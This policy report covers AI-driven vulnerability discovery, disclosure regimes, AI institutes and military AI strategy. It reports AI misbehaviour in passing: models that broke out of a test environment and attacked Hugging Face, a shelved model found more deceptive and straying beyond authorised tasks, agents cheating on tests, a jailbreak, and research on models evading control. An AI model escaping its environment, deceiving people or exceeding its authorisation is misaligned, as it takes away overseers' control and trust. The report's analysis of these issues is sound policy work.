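The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) was built for a small number of flaws. Its board normally meets once a month, and in fiscal 2023 it disclosed 39 flaws. Between May and November 2026, Anthropic's count of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day. If an agency used AI to find flaws at that rate, the board would have more than 600 new flaws to review at each meeting, and specialists from ten departments would have five business days to object to each. President Trump has told the national security agencies to give their staff the most advanced models, so this could happen soon.

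AI should also make rediscovery faster, because teams that run similar models on the same code are likely to get overlapping lists of flaws, whereas people who examine it by hand may look in different places. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a serious flaw in PHP, the language behind a large share of websites, and another company, Wiz, found it independently. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In another case, a team at AISLE found and fixed a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic's report, according to VulnCheck.

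Nobody has yet measured the yearly rediscovery rate for the kind of flaws governments keep secret. The table below applies the earlier formula to two higher rates, which are illustrations, not estimates.

| Yearly chance that someone else finds the flaw | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Time until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's 2017 figure) | 6% | 11% | 25% | 11.8 years |
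| 30% (illustration) | 30% | 51% | 83% | 1.9 years |
| 60% (illustration) | 60% | 84% | 99% | 9 months |

Under the VEP charter, the board reconsiders once a year each flaw it has kept secret. That seems reasonable at RAND's rediscovery rate, but at 60 percent, somebody else would probably have found the flaw before the first review. The rate for flaws the NSA holds is probably lower than for those in open-source projects that many companies are scanning at once, because some of the agency's targets use software that few other people can examine.

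Faster rediscovery also makes a flaw less useful to the agency that keeps it, since the next patch may close it. An agency that can easily find replacements loses less by disclosing. But a military planner could respond to the same facts by using a flaw quickly, before it disappears. The argument for disclosure also depends on how many flaws there are. If AI can find most of the flaws in a program, as Anthropic hopes, each disclosure brings that program closer to being secure, and the argument becomes much stronger.

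### Companies with more flaws than the NSA

Healey estimated at the Defcon hacker conference in 2016 that the NSA held only dozens of flaws, while most of the audience had guessed hundreds, as Fortune (2016) reported. By November 2026, outside firms had confirmed about 4,100 more of Anthropic's findings than the company had passed on to maintainers after review. Some of those are duplicates, and many would be no use to a spy. Even so, Anthropic probably knows of far more unpatched flaws than the NSA did in 2016.

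The VEP covers only government agencies, so companies set their own rules. Glasswing's partners originally had to keep their findings within the programme, but in May Anthropic let them share these with regulators, maintainers and the public, according to Quartz (2026). Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company now normally publishes flaws 90 days after reporting them. From January 2027 it will shorten this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. These deadlines apply only to flaws Anthropic has reported. For those still waiting to be reported, it states only that it aims to notify the maintainers as soon as possible.

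Anthropic has no evident wish to exploit these flaws. But a large backlog is dangerous even when everyone involved wants to clear it, because thieves could steal it, as the Shadow Brokers showed.

Anthropic's ledger does have one feature that would suit the VEP. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, the company publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the description existed when the hash was published. If the government did this, the public could see how many flaws it was keeping and for how long, without learning what they were. Officials would presumably object that rivals would learn the number too.

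### Changing the process

In 2016 Healey called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process "a good process for a critical function". Ten years later, he and Daniel argue that the coming surge in flaws found by AI requires changes to how the United States withholds flaws for use in offensive operations. Their views carry weight because Daniel oversaw the process in the Obama White House and neither man opposes hacking by governments.

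The charter is under most strain where it requires a committee to consider every flaw. One possible remedy is to send new flaws to the software's maker automatically after a few days unless an agency asks to keep a particular one. Permission to keep it would expire after some months. The board could then spend its time on the few flaws that an agency wants to keep. Agencies would probably object that a few days is too short to learn how a flaw could be used. The maker might also be unable to handle the volume, so automatic disclosure would need the same pacing that maintainers have asked of Anthropic.

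### Gold Eagle

The government's main response to AI-found flaws has been a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which Executive Order 14409 called for and the White House launched on 14 July 2026. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA. It can coordinate repairs but cannot order a company to make them, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out.

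Officials have explained the route of a report only in outline:

1. Anyone can submit a flaw through VINCE, an online platform that Carnegie Mellon University operates. Steptoe, a law firm, notes that people can do this anonymously.
2. Software removes duplicates, checks whether the flaw is real and ranks it by urgency.
3. Analysts at the university's CERT Coordination Center consider whether to coordinate disclosure with the maker.
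4. Engineers from government and industry help to fix the most urgent flaws.
5. The clearinghouse distributes patches and advice to companies that run essential services, and details of the flaw appear on VINCE.

The arrangements are still changing. According to CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon*, CISA has moved its own cases to a new version of the platform, and anyone who wants the agency to act on a report has had to use that version since 17 November.

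The NSA's role in the clearinghouse is unclear. The agency is part of the Pentagon, which helps manage the clearinghouse, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) by the law firm Wiley. It also serves as the VEP's secretariat and shares a leader with Cyber Command. A company that reports a flaw to Gold Eagle might reasonably wonder whether the government will exploit the flaw or get it fixed.

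Most of the evidence suggests that the flaws will be fixed. ExecutiveGov reports CISA's assurance that its disclosure programme will keep its established standards, and CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* says the agency aims to publish at the same time as the maker and the finder. When CISA told federal agencies to accept reports of flaws in their own systems, it also set a helpful precedent by promising not to pass those reports to the VEP, according to Bradbury in *CISA launches security bug reporting program*. The government does not appear to have made the same promise publicly for Gold Eagle.

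Such a promise would leave two gaps. First, the executive order also directs the clearinghouse to find flaws itself, and officials said it would use models such as Mythos to do so. The VEP exists to consider flaws that the government finds, so an agency could ask to keep such a flaw secret. Second, even if the government always discloses, its hackers could use what the clearinghouse knows between the report and the patch. A published rule that kept reports from Cyber Command and the NSA's spies until a patch was available would close the second gap, though the NSA's defensive teams would want to see the reports sooner.

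Specialists have more practical doubts. Katie Moussouris, the former Microsoft strategist, told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT center did not have enough analysts for a programme of this size. She thought checking reports and removing duplicates would have "real value" if the government did it well. But most researchers will still report flaws straight to a program's maker, so the clearinghouse will see only a fraction of all flaws. She also warned that hackers could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place" by breaking into its database.

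Alex Stamos, the security chief of a company that protects AI-written code, saw no need for Gold Eagle because Congress had already given CISA the job of telling people about flaws. He wanted the administration to rehire the staff CISA had lost. Others questioned the choice of the Treasury, which has close ties to banks but little experience with software flaws. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, was more positive about one part of the plan. He thought telling people about a flaw and what to do about it was an important job for government. Giving people that information is also how Gold Eagle could help most with the problem Google identified, because attackers are exploiting flaws users could already have patched.

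Companies are meanwhile deciding for themselves when to involve the government. In October, OpenAI proposed a five-stage plan for handling critical flaws in widely used software, based on its experience with PHP. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and build a fix. Organisations that need time to prepare, such as hosting companies, hear about it next, then government agencies. More companies learn of it before the patch is released, and users get guidance afterwards. Officials would therefore learn of a flaw when a fix exists or is well under way, which would leave them little time to exploit it.

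### China's 48-hour rule

China involves the state much earlier in the disclosure process. Regulations that took effect in September 2021 require makers of network products to report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The rules also restrict publication before a patch is ready and forbid sharing unpublished details with foreigners other than the product's maker.

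The ministry shares the reports with other parts of the government. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traced them to bodies connected with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The government also enforces the system. In late 2021 a researcher at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, and told the American foundation that maintains the software. Chinese media reported that the industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told it promptly.

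If a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch, as Anthropic has found, the Chinese government would typically know about it 12 days before users could protect themselves. The rule has a defensive use, since officials can warn operators. But it also gives the state's hackers flaws that others found, and that supply should grow as Chinese companies adopt AI tools.

The American process covers flaws the government has found or bought, and it gives some civilian departments a vote. China's rule covers flaws in the private sector, and no comparable vote is visible from outside. American advocates of secrecy can fairly say that China would not match American disclosures, but that is a weak reason to keep secret a flaw in software that Americans use. If a Chinese company is likely to find the same flaw and must report it to the Chinese government within two days, an American agency that keeps it secret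 leaves the United States exposed to China.

The rule also complicates plans like OpenAI's. Chinese companies distribute and host a great deal of open-source software, so they need early warning as much as anyone. But if a flaw affects their products, they may have to report it to their government at once, and the Chinese state could learn of it before a patch is available. Excluding these companies from early warning would leave their customers unprotected.

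### Flaws in the models themselves

AI models have flaws of their own. A model may exceed its developer's limits when given certain inputs, reveal private information from its training data, or behave badly in situations nobody tested. The cause usually lies in the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, so engineers have no faulty line of code to correct.

A state that expects to face a rival's AI in war has a reason to keep flaws in AI models secret. If the rival's headquarters relies on a model to sort intelligence, a dependable way to mislead that model could be more useful than access to the network. There is no public evidence that any government is collecting flaws for this purpose, though a successful collection would be secret. The same incentive led the NSA to keep EternalBlue secret, and it gets stronger the more a government treats superiority in AI as a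 necessity.

Researchers have so far written mostly about how to report model flaws to the people who can deal with them. In *Securing AI* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Wyatt Hoffman of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology considered how far the rules for disclosing software flaws would carry over to AI. They warned that developers may be unable to remove a flaw completely from a machine-learning system, and that a partial fix can make the system perform worse. Users may therefore have to decide how much risk to accept, and they need to know about the flaw to do so.

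Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), found that flaw reporting for general-purpose AI lagged far behind flaw reporting in software security. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who look for them in good faith, and a shared system for sending reports to every developer a flaw might affect. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* likewise calls for a process for developers to tell each other about significant risks and how to reduce them.

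These proposals assume that the person who finds a flaw wants to report it. A government that would rather keep the flaw secret needs a process for weighing secrecy against disclosure, and the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is a poor fit. Its charter was written for weaknesses in information systems and excludes the misuse of a device's existing features. Many model flaws look like such misuse, since the user only has to type something the developer did not anticipate. An agency could plausibly decide that it did not have to submit them for review.

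Extending the charter to AI models would not be enough, because flaws in AI differ from flaws in software in several ways. The VEP's central choice is between using a flaw and getting it patched. If there is no patch, telling the public may mainly help attackers, and a confidential warning to developers makes more sense. Developers can add filters, watch for suspicious use or keep the model away from dangerous tools. A company that runs a model on its own computers can make these changes for all its customers in a day, which is usually faster than a software update, but it cannot recall weights it has released for anyone to download.

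An input that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, partly because developers use similar data and training methods. A report to a single developer therefore leaves the rest exposed, which is why Longpre and colleagues wanted a shared reporting system. Similarly, a flaw that a government finds in a rival's model is quite likely to be present in its own. The Pentagon plans to use commercial language models on its classified networks, so an agency that kept such a flaw secret could leave American headquarters open to the same attack. The exposure might last for years because the flaw is hard to patch.

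The most important difference is that some AI flaws can cause harm without an attacker. A software flaw like the one behind EternalBlue does nothing until somebody exploits it, so VEP reviewers consider how likely others are to find it. A model that pursues the wrong goal under unusual conditions can cause damage even if nobody knows the flaw exists, so keeping the flaw secret from rivals offers no protection. An equities process for AI could reasonably let agencies argue over whether to disclose flaws that only an attacker can trigger. But if a flaw might lead a model to escape its operators' control, every developer with a similar model needs the warning, including those in rival countries.

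## Which AI risks the state acts on

A government that sees AI mainly as a security matter will tend to act first on risks that involve an enemy, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, because its institutions already know how to handle them. Malfunction, loss of control and harm to society tend to come later, even if no official ever decides that they matter less. For example, a model that pursues the wrong goal can cause harm without an attacker, so agencies that prepare for attackers may overlook it.

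The state acts more readily on AI risks that involve an enemy because these fit the ordinary work of security agencies. An intelligence agency already follows hostile hackers and foreign weapons programmes, so when a new model appears, its analysts can ask whether the model would help them. The agency has specialists who can judge the answer and secret material to test against. It can also deny the enemy access or warn likely victims. If an American company's model behaves badly by itself, the agency has nobody to spy on or deter. The obvious remedy is to delay the model, which officials may see as helping China. Lost jobs and biased decisions are even further from an intelligence agency's usual work.

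Loss of control involves no foreign enemy, but officials can describe a system that resists shutdown as if it were one, and armed forces have their own reasons to want systems that obey. If the selection effect is real, a government that adopts a security frame can be expected to keep its work on misuse and cut its work on social harm, and it might keep or cut its work on loss of control. The British and American AI institutes offer a rough test, because both governments removed "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025.

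### The British institute

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. According to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, its early tests would probably cover four areas:

- abilities that could help someone cause harm, for example through cybercrime, biology or disinformation;
- effects on society, including bias, manipulation and loss of trust in institutions;
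- how well a model's safeguards stand up to attack;
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the institute's concerns, all of which involve a wrongdoer. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle nevertheless said that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the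 start.

Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. He also cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and said the country must not ignore these risks.

The AI Security Institute's current work supports him. Its website gives seven examples of research areas. Three of them, alignment, control and autonomy, concern systems that may not do what people want, and the autonomy research includes studying whether models can evade attempts to control them. Two more, cyber misuse and safeguards, concern misuse. The other two are AI's influence on people's views and society's ability to cope as AI spreads. The list does not show how the institute divides its £66 million a year, but loss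 of control is clearly a large part of its programme.

This is evidence against a simple version of the selection effect, in which treating AI as a security issue leads the state to drop every risk that doesn't involve an enemy. The institute stayed in a civilian ministry, which may have helped it keep working on risks without one. Its work on bias did end, as the selection effect predicts, but bias and free speech had also become partisan subjects, and a government might have kept a technical body away from them for that reason alone.

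### The American institute

The US AI Safety Institute also dates from November 2023. The Commerce Department gave it the job of developing standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content. President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum then extended its work to the misuse of models and to malicious behaviour by the models themselves.

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, he complained that people had long used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation. But the new center was still mostly about security. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directed it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The statement doesn't mention loss of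 control, and the closest risk it mentions is "covert, malicious behavior", which CAISI was to look for in adversaries' AI systems.

The word "demonstrable" suggests another explanation for the choice. Testers can show that a model finds software flaws, but in 2025 they would have had a much harder time showing that one might escape its operators. That reason weakened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. The center's stated aims did not change afterward, even when the administration renamed it again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

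The table compares what the two governments have said their institutes are for.

| | UK, 2023 | UK, 2026 | US, 2023–24 | US, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Harm to society | Yes, including bias | Yes, but not bias | Partly, through AI-generated content | Not named |
| Rival countries' AI | No separate aim | No separate aim | No separate aim | Yes |

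The new American aims are as much about competition as about adversaries. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

CAISI's publications are more varied. NIST lists the center's assessments of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. Z.ai released one of these models in August 2026, two months after the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities. The public can therefore learn more from CAISI about recent Chinese models than about the strongest American ones. But the center has also written about AI agents that cheat on tests and published advice on handling incidents during training and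 evaluation, the stage at which OpenAI's models escaped.

Some of this work reached the center through cybersecurity. In May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presented plans to limit the damage to essential services if AI systems fail. The plans came from the administration's AI Action Plan, which called for adding AI to the procedures organisations already use for incidents such as computer break-ins. A security institution can take on a malfunction more easily when it resembles an incident that somebody already knows how to manage.

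Observers disagreed from the start about the 2025 change to the US AI Safety Institute. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described it for Americans for Responsible Innovation as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie was right about misuse testing, which continued, but Carvao's account better fits the stated aims, which officials will use to decide what to cut.

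### Whether national-security language lowers the bar

Governments also have to decide how safe a system must be before anyone relies on it. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an AI arms race has weakened this standard. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the large AI companies.

Khlaaf and West begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later devised ways to judge the risks of nuclear power. Starr thought engineers should measure a risk and, in a democracy, let others decide how much to accept. He proposed that the upper limit on risk from nuclear power should match the ordinary risks of daily life, about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr did this work during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and West see no reason why competition with China should exempt AI from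 similar discipline.

Safety engineers still use numerical limits. One common scale has four levels for equipment that must work in an emergency. The least demanding level allows the equipment to fail up to one time in ten when needed, and the most demanding allows no more than one time in 10,000. Engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system meets its limit in a particular setting.

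According to Khlaaf and West, AI developers have borrowed this vocabulary without the numbers. A developer may promise that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" without defining a catastrophe or stating how small the chance must be. Developers also rely on general tests of what a model can do, whereas aviation regulators approve a specific aircraft design for specific conditions. An officer who hears that a model has a safety case may wrongly assume that it meets the usual military standard. The arms race gives that officer a reason to approve the model quickly. If the model is fragile, it gives adversaries new ways to attack, so a quick approval could make the country less secure.

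Khlaaf and West regard fears about a model's intentions as speculative, and don't think governments should simply pay more attention to loss of control. They blame "AI safety" organisations as well as companies for drawing attention away from ordinary reliability. They also criticise the British institute, among other bodies, for relying too much on capability tests. In the *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, their organisation, the AI Now Institute, also treated the British institute's partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards military uses of frontier AI.

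Supporters of capability tests can reply that the tests were never meant to certify anything. DSIT said in 2023 that the British institute would not designate any system as safe. A general-purpose model also has no single use, so nobody can calculate a meaningful failure rate until customers decide what to use it for. A capability test can give a warning before then, and Khlaaf and West accept that such tests can be useful when testers run them systematically. Their dismissal of autonomous behaviour has also become less convincing since the attack on Hugging Face.

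These replies do not answer the paper's main complaint. A test of hacking ability does not show whether a model is reliable enough to recommend targets, and no legislature has set the acceptable failure rate. The paper is less convincing about why standards are loose. Companies have commercial reasons to prefer loose standards, and they made the same vague promises about civilian products. National-security language may have given them a better excuse for what they already wanted to do.

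### Two companies, four weeks

The American government went well beyond testing in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

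An official told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The immediate cause was apparently Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards that might have given anyone access to Fable's hacking abilities. The official wanted the model locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that this happened before the classified test ordered ten days earlier could have been ready.

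On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was limiting the release at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* reports that Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, after 19 days. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6.

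### The dispute over licensing

Critics on the left and the right concluded that the United States now had a licensing system for frontier models, whatever officials called it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the government's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single step did. The government was deciding what standards the most powerful models had to meet, who could use them early and when the public could have them. OpenAI's consent was formally voluntary, but the company had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused.

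On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made much the same argument and complained that nobody, not even the administration, knew the requirements for approval. Transformer, which covers AI policy, accepted that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but objected to the method because officials had acted after the release, without a formal test, and had stretched a law written for a different purpose.

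Some critics were more worried about favouritism. On 9 June, before the restrictions, Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* noted that Executive Order 14409 never defines the "trusted partners" who get early access or limits how long their advantage can last. The government and a few large developers could keep a strong model to themselves indefinitely. The Center for American Progress imagined an administration giving early access to one political party before an election and denying it to the other.

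The administration mainly answers that the arrangement is voluntary, since the executive order disclaims any mandatory licence. Export controls are a separate legal power, and the June directive formally restricted only foreigners. The official who spoke to Axios described a temporary response to a particular danger, and both companies' models did become widely available within three weeks. According to the Brennan Center, the administration's allies also denied that its feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude played a part.

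The legal argument is correct, but the critics describe the practical situation better. A frontier developer planning a release in July 2026 had to assume that the government could stop it, and that refusing a request could bring a worse outcome than agreeing. The comparison with a licence fails, however, because a normal licensing system publishes its conditions and lets a rejected applicant appeal, and this one did neither. The comparison also rests on two cases in a single month, when officials were plainly improvising. The Center for American Progress, which distrusts this administration, concedes that another administration might have restricted Mythos too. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

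### What the security argument achieved

In June 2026, Trump signed an order for classified testing of powerful AI models before release, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos's hacking abilities. The order was an odd success for people who had long wanted governments to check such models before release. California's legislature had passed a bill requiring safety precautions from the largest developers, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. In January 2025, Trump repealed the Biden order that had required developers to report safety test results to the government.

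Part of the difference is that the danger had become concrete. A tool that finds thousands of flaws in software used by banks and hospitals might have led any government to act. But the attack on Hugging Face was concrete too, and the most visible federal step on AI safety in the following months was an accord that the White House published on 29 September, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe it as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

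Executive Order 14409's threshold concerns only cyber capability. It may also catch some models that are dangerous in other ways, since the models that are best at hacking tend to be the most capable overall. Once government testers have such a model, they could also check whether it deceives people, but the order does not require this, and the government has published nothing showing that they do it. A model with modest hacking skills and a tendency to ignore its instructions could fall below the threshold and not be tested under the order.

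OpenAI had alignment problems of this kind itself. On 28 September, the day before the accord, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

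OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of what the model itself might do, a risk that no published federal test covers, whereas the government had delayed GPT-5.6 over possible misuse. OpenAI's decision shows that a company will sometimes give up a release over alignment without an order from the state. The company also had commercial reasons, since customers are unlikely to trust an agent that exceeds its instructions. But OpenAI had set the standard and run the tests itself, the arrangement Khlaaf and West object to. The executive order would not have stopped a less cautious developer with the same results from releasing its model. The British institute studies alignment and tests leading models before release, but its founding paper gave it no responsibility for release decisions.

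## Speed, testing and safety discipline in the military

No law requires a frontier model to pass a government safety test before release, so much depends on how carefully the Pentagon tests a model before relying on it. Competition with China gives the Pentagon a reason to hurry, but military rivalry does not always make institutions less cautious. The US Navy has run nuclear reactors at sea since 1955 without a reactor accident, and for much of that time it was in an arms race with the Soviet Union.

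### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry about cutting corners into a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and the winner's precautions determine how likely it is to end in disaster. The model has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
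- µ shows how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When it is low, a weak team can win by cutting corners.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity. At 0, a team does not care who wins. At 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the others, while a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

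Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1 and µ is 2. One team has a capability of 1.6 and the other 1.0.

If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a higher risk of disaster if it wins. These balance at *s* = µ/*en* = 2/2 = 1, so both teams take full precautions and the stronger one wins safely.

If each team knows only its own capability, its equilibrium safety level is *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which here is half its capability. The stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the weaker team 0.5. The stronger team still wins, with a score of 0.8 to 0.5, but now with a 20 percent risk of disaster.

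If both capabilities are public, the stronger team knows it leads by 0.6. It sets its safety at 0.6, the lead divided by enmity, which gives it a score of 1.0. The weaker team could match that score only by taking no precautions, and then winning would mean certain disaster. The stronger team wins, with a 40 percent risk of disaster.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety level | Risk for this pair | Average risk for all such pairs |
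|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 0.8 | 20% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 0.6 | 40% | 42% |

More information raises the danger because teams can see when cutting corners would benefit them. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind gives up some safety to stay ahead. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, publishing everything can be safer than letting each team know only about itself, although complete ignorance is still the safest.

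Halving enmity in the example cuts the average risks to 19 percent with private information and 23 percent with public information. With five teams and full enmity, the risk is 60 percent even when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust and merging projects. They also see a case for keeping capabilities secret when enmity is high, but warn that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Their argument gives no reason to hide safety methods or accident reports, because it concerns only secrecy about capabilities.

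The model makes the strong assumptions that safety always reduces speed, capabilities never change, the winner takes everything and nobody can enforce an agreement. A reader in the online discussion *AI arms race* suggested adding a government regulator to the model, and objected that developers have some reason to make systems safe because unsafe ones may not work well in the real world. That objection is especially relevant to armed forces, since a weapon that fails in battle is no use to them. But it applies best to faults that show up quickly. An AI system that works well for a year before misreading a crisis would seem successful until then.

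Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talking about a race can be dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it encourages developers to hurry and makes cooperation harder. In the model, such talk would raise *e*. None of this shows what real armed forces do, but it helps explain why the way they describe the contest matters.

### The January 2026 strategy

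Defence secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future" in the strategy he signed on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He used it to launch seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each under a single leader who must report progress every month and give a first demonstration within six months. One, Agent Network, covers AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, GenAI.mil, would give leading commercial models to three million military and civilian staff.

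In the memorandum's most quoted sentence, Hegseth told the Pentagon to treat "the risks of not moving fast enough" as greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment". Many readers will take "alignment" in the AI researchers' sense, as a property of the models, but Hegseth may have meant agreement between offices. He did not define the word, the surrounding paragraph is about how fast the department learns and adopts technology, and elsewhere in the memorandum he used "aligned" and "aligns" for policies that fit together. He was therefore accepting either less dependable models or less coordination, and the rest of the memorandum points towards less checking in both cases.

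Hegseth's list of "blockers" to eliminate includes rules on data sharing, contracting and hiring, which plausibly waste a lot of time. It also includes "test and evaluation and certification" and Authorizations to Operate, the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. He told officials to treat trade-offs between risks as if the country were at war, and to do the same with other offices' "equities", which he called subjective questions. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute.

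He also wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. Unless a company gave testers early access, there would be a month at most to examine, approve and install a model. The memorandum requires the AI office to measure how fast it deploys systems, how much people use them and how much they help the mission. The unclassified text does not require a count of failures or accidents. Since future funding depends mainly on the usage and mission figures, a project leader who delays a launch to fix a fault could lose funding.

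There is a reasonable case for the strategy. Pentagon software approvals can take many months, and an old model may be less reliable and easier to attack than its replacement. Testing systems with troops also reveals problems that laboratory tests miss. Hegseth left legal requirements in place, and Congress has added some. Annett and Giordano note that both armed services committees' versions of the defence act for fiscal 2026 called for AI governance frameworks and for teams to assess and oversee models. But testing can delay deployment, and the strategy sets a deadline only for deployment.

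### Fewer testers, and the rules on autonomous weapons

Hegseth had already cut the office best placed to delay a weapon, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge their own programmes. The office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and its director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive) and to stop using support contractors. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year and said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require.

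The office kept its legal role. A major weapon still cannot enter full production until the director has reported on its tests, and the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive that requirement. The services also have their own testers. But the office now has half as many people to examine weapons that more often use AI, which is harder to test than most equipment because its behaviour can change with small differences in its surroundings. Much military AI is also software outside any major weapons programme, so the legal requirement may not apply to it.

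The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It allows weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, provided that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and the weapons pass realistic tests. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for an urgent military need. Some kinds are exempt, including certain human-supervised defences against incoming missiles.

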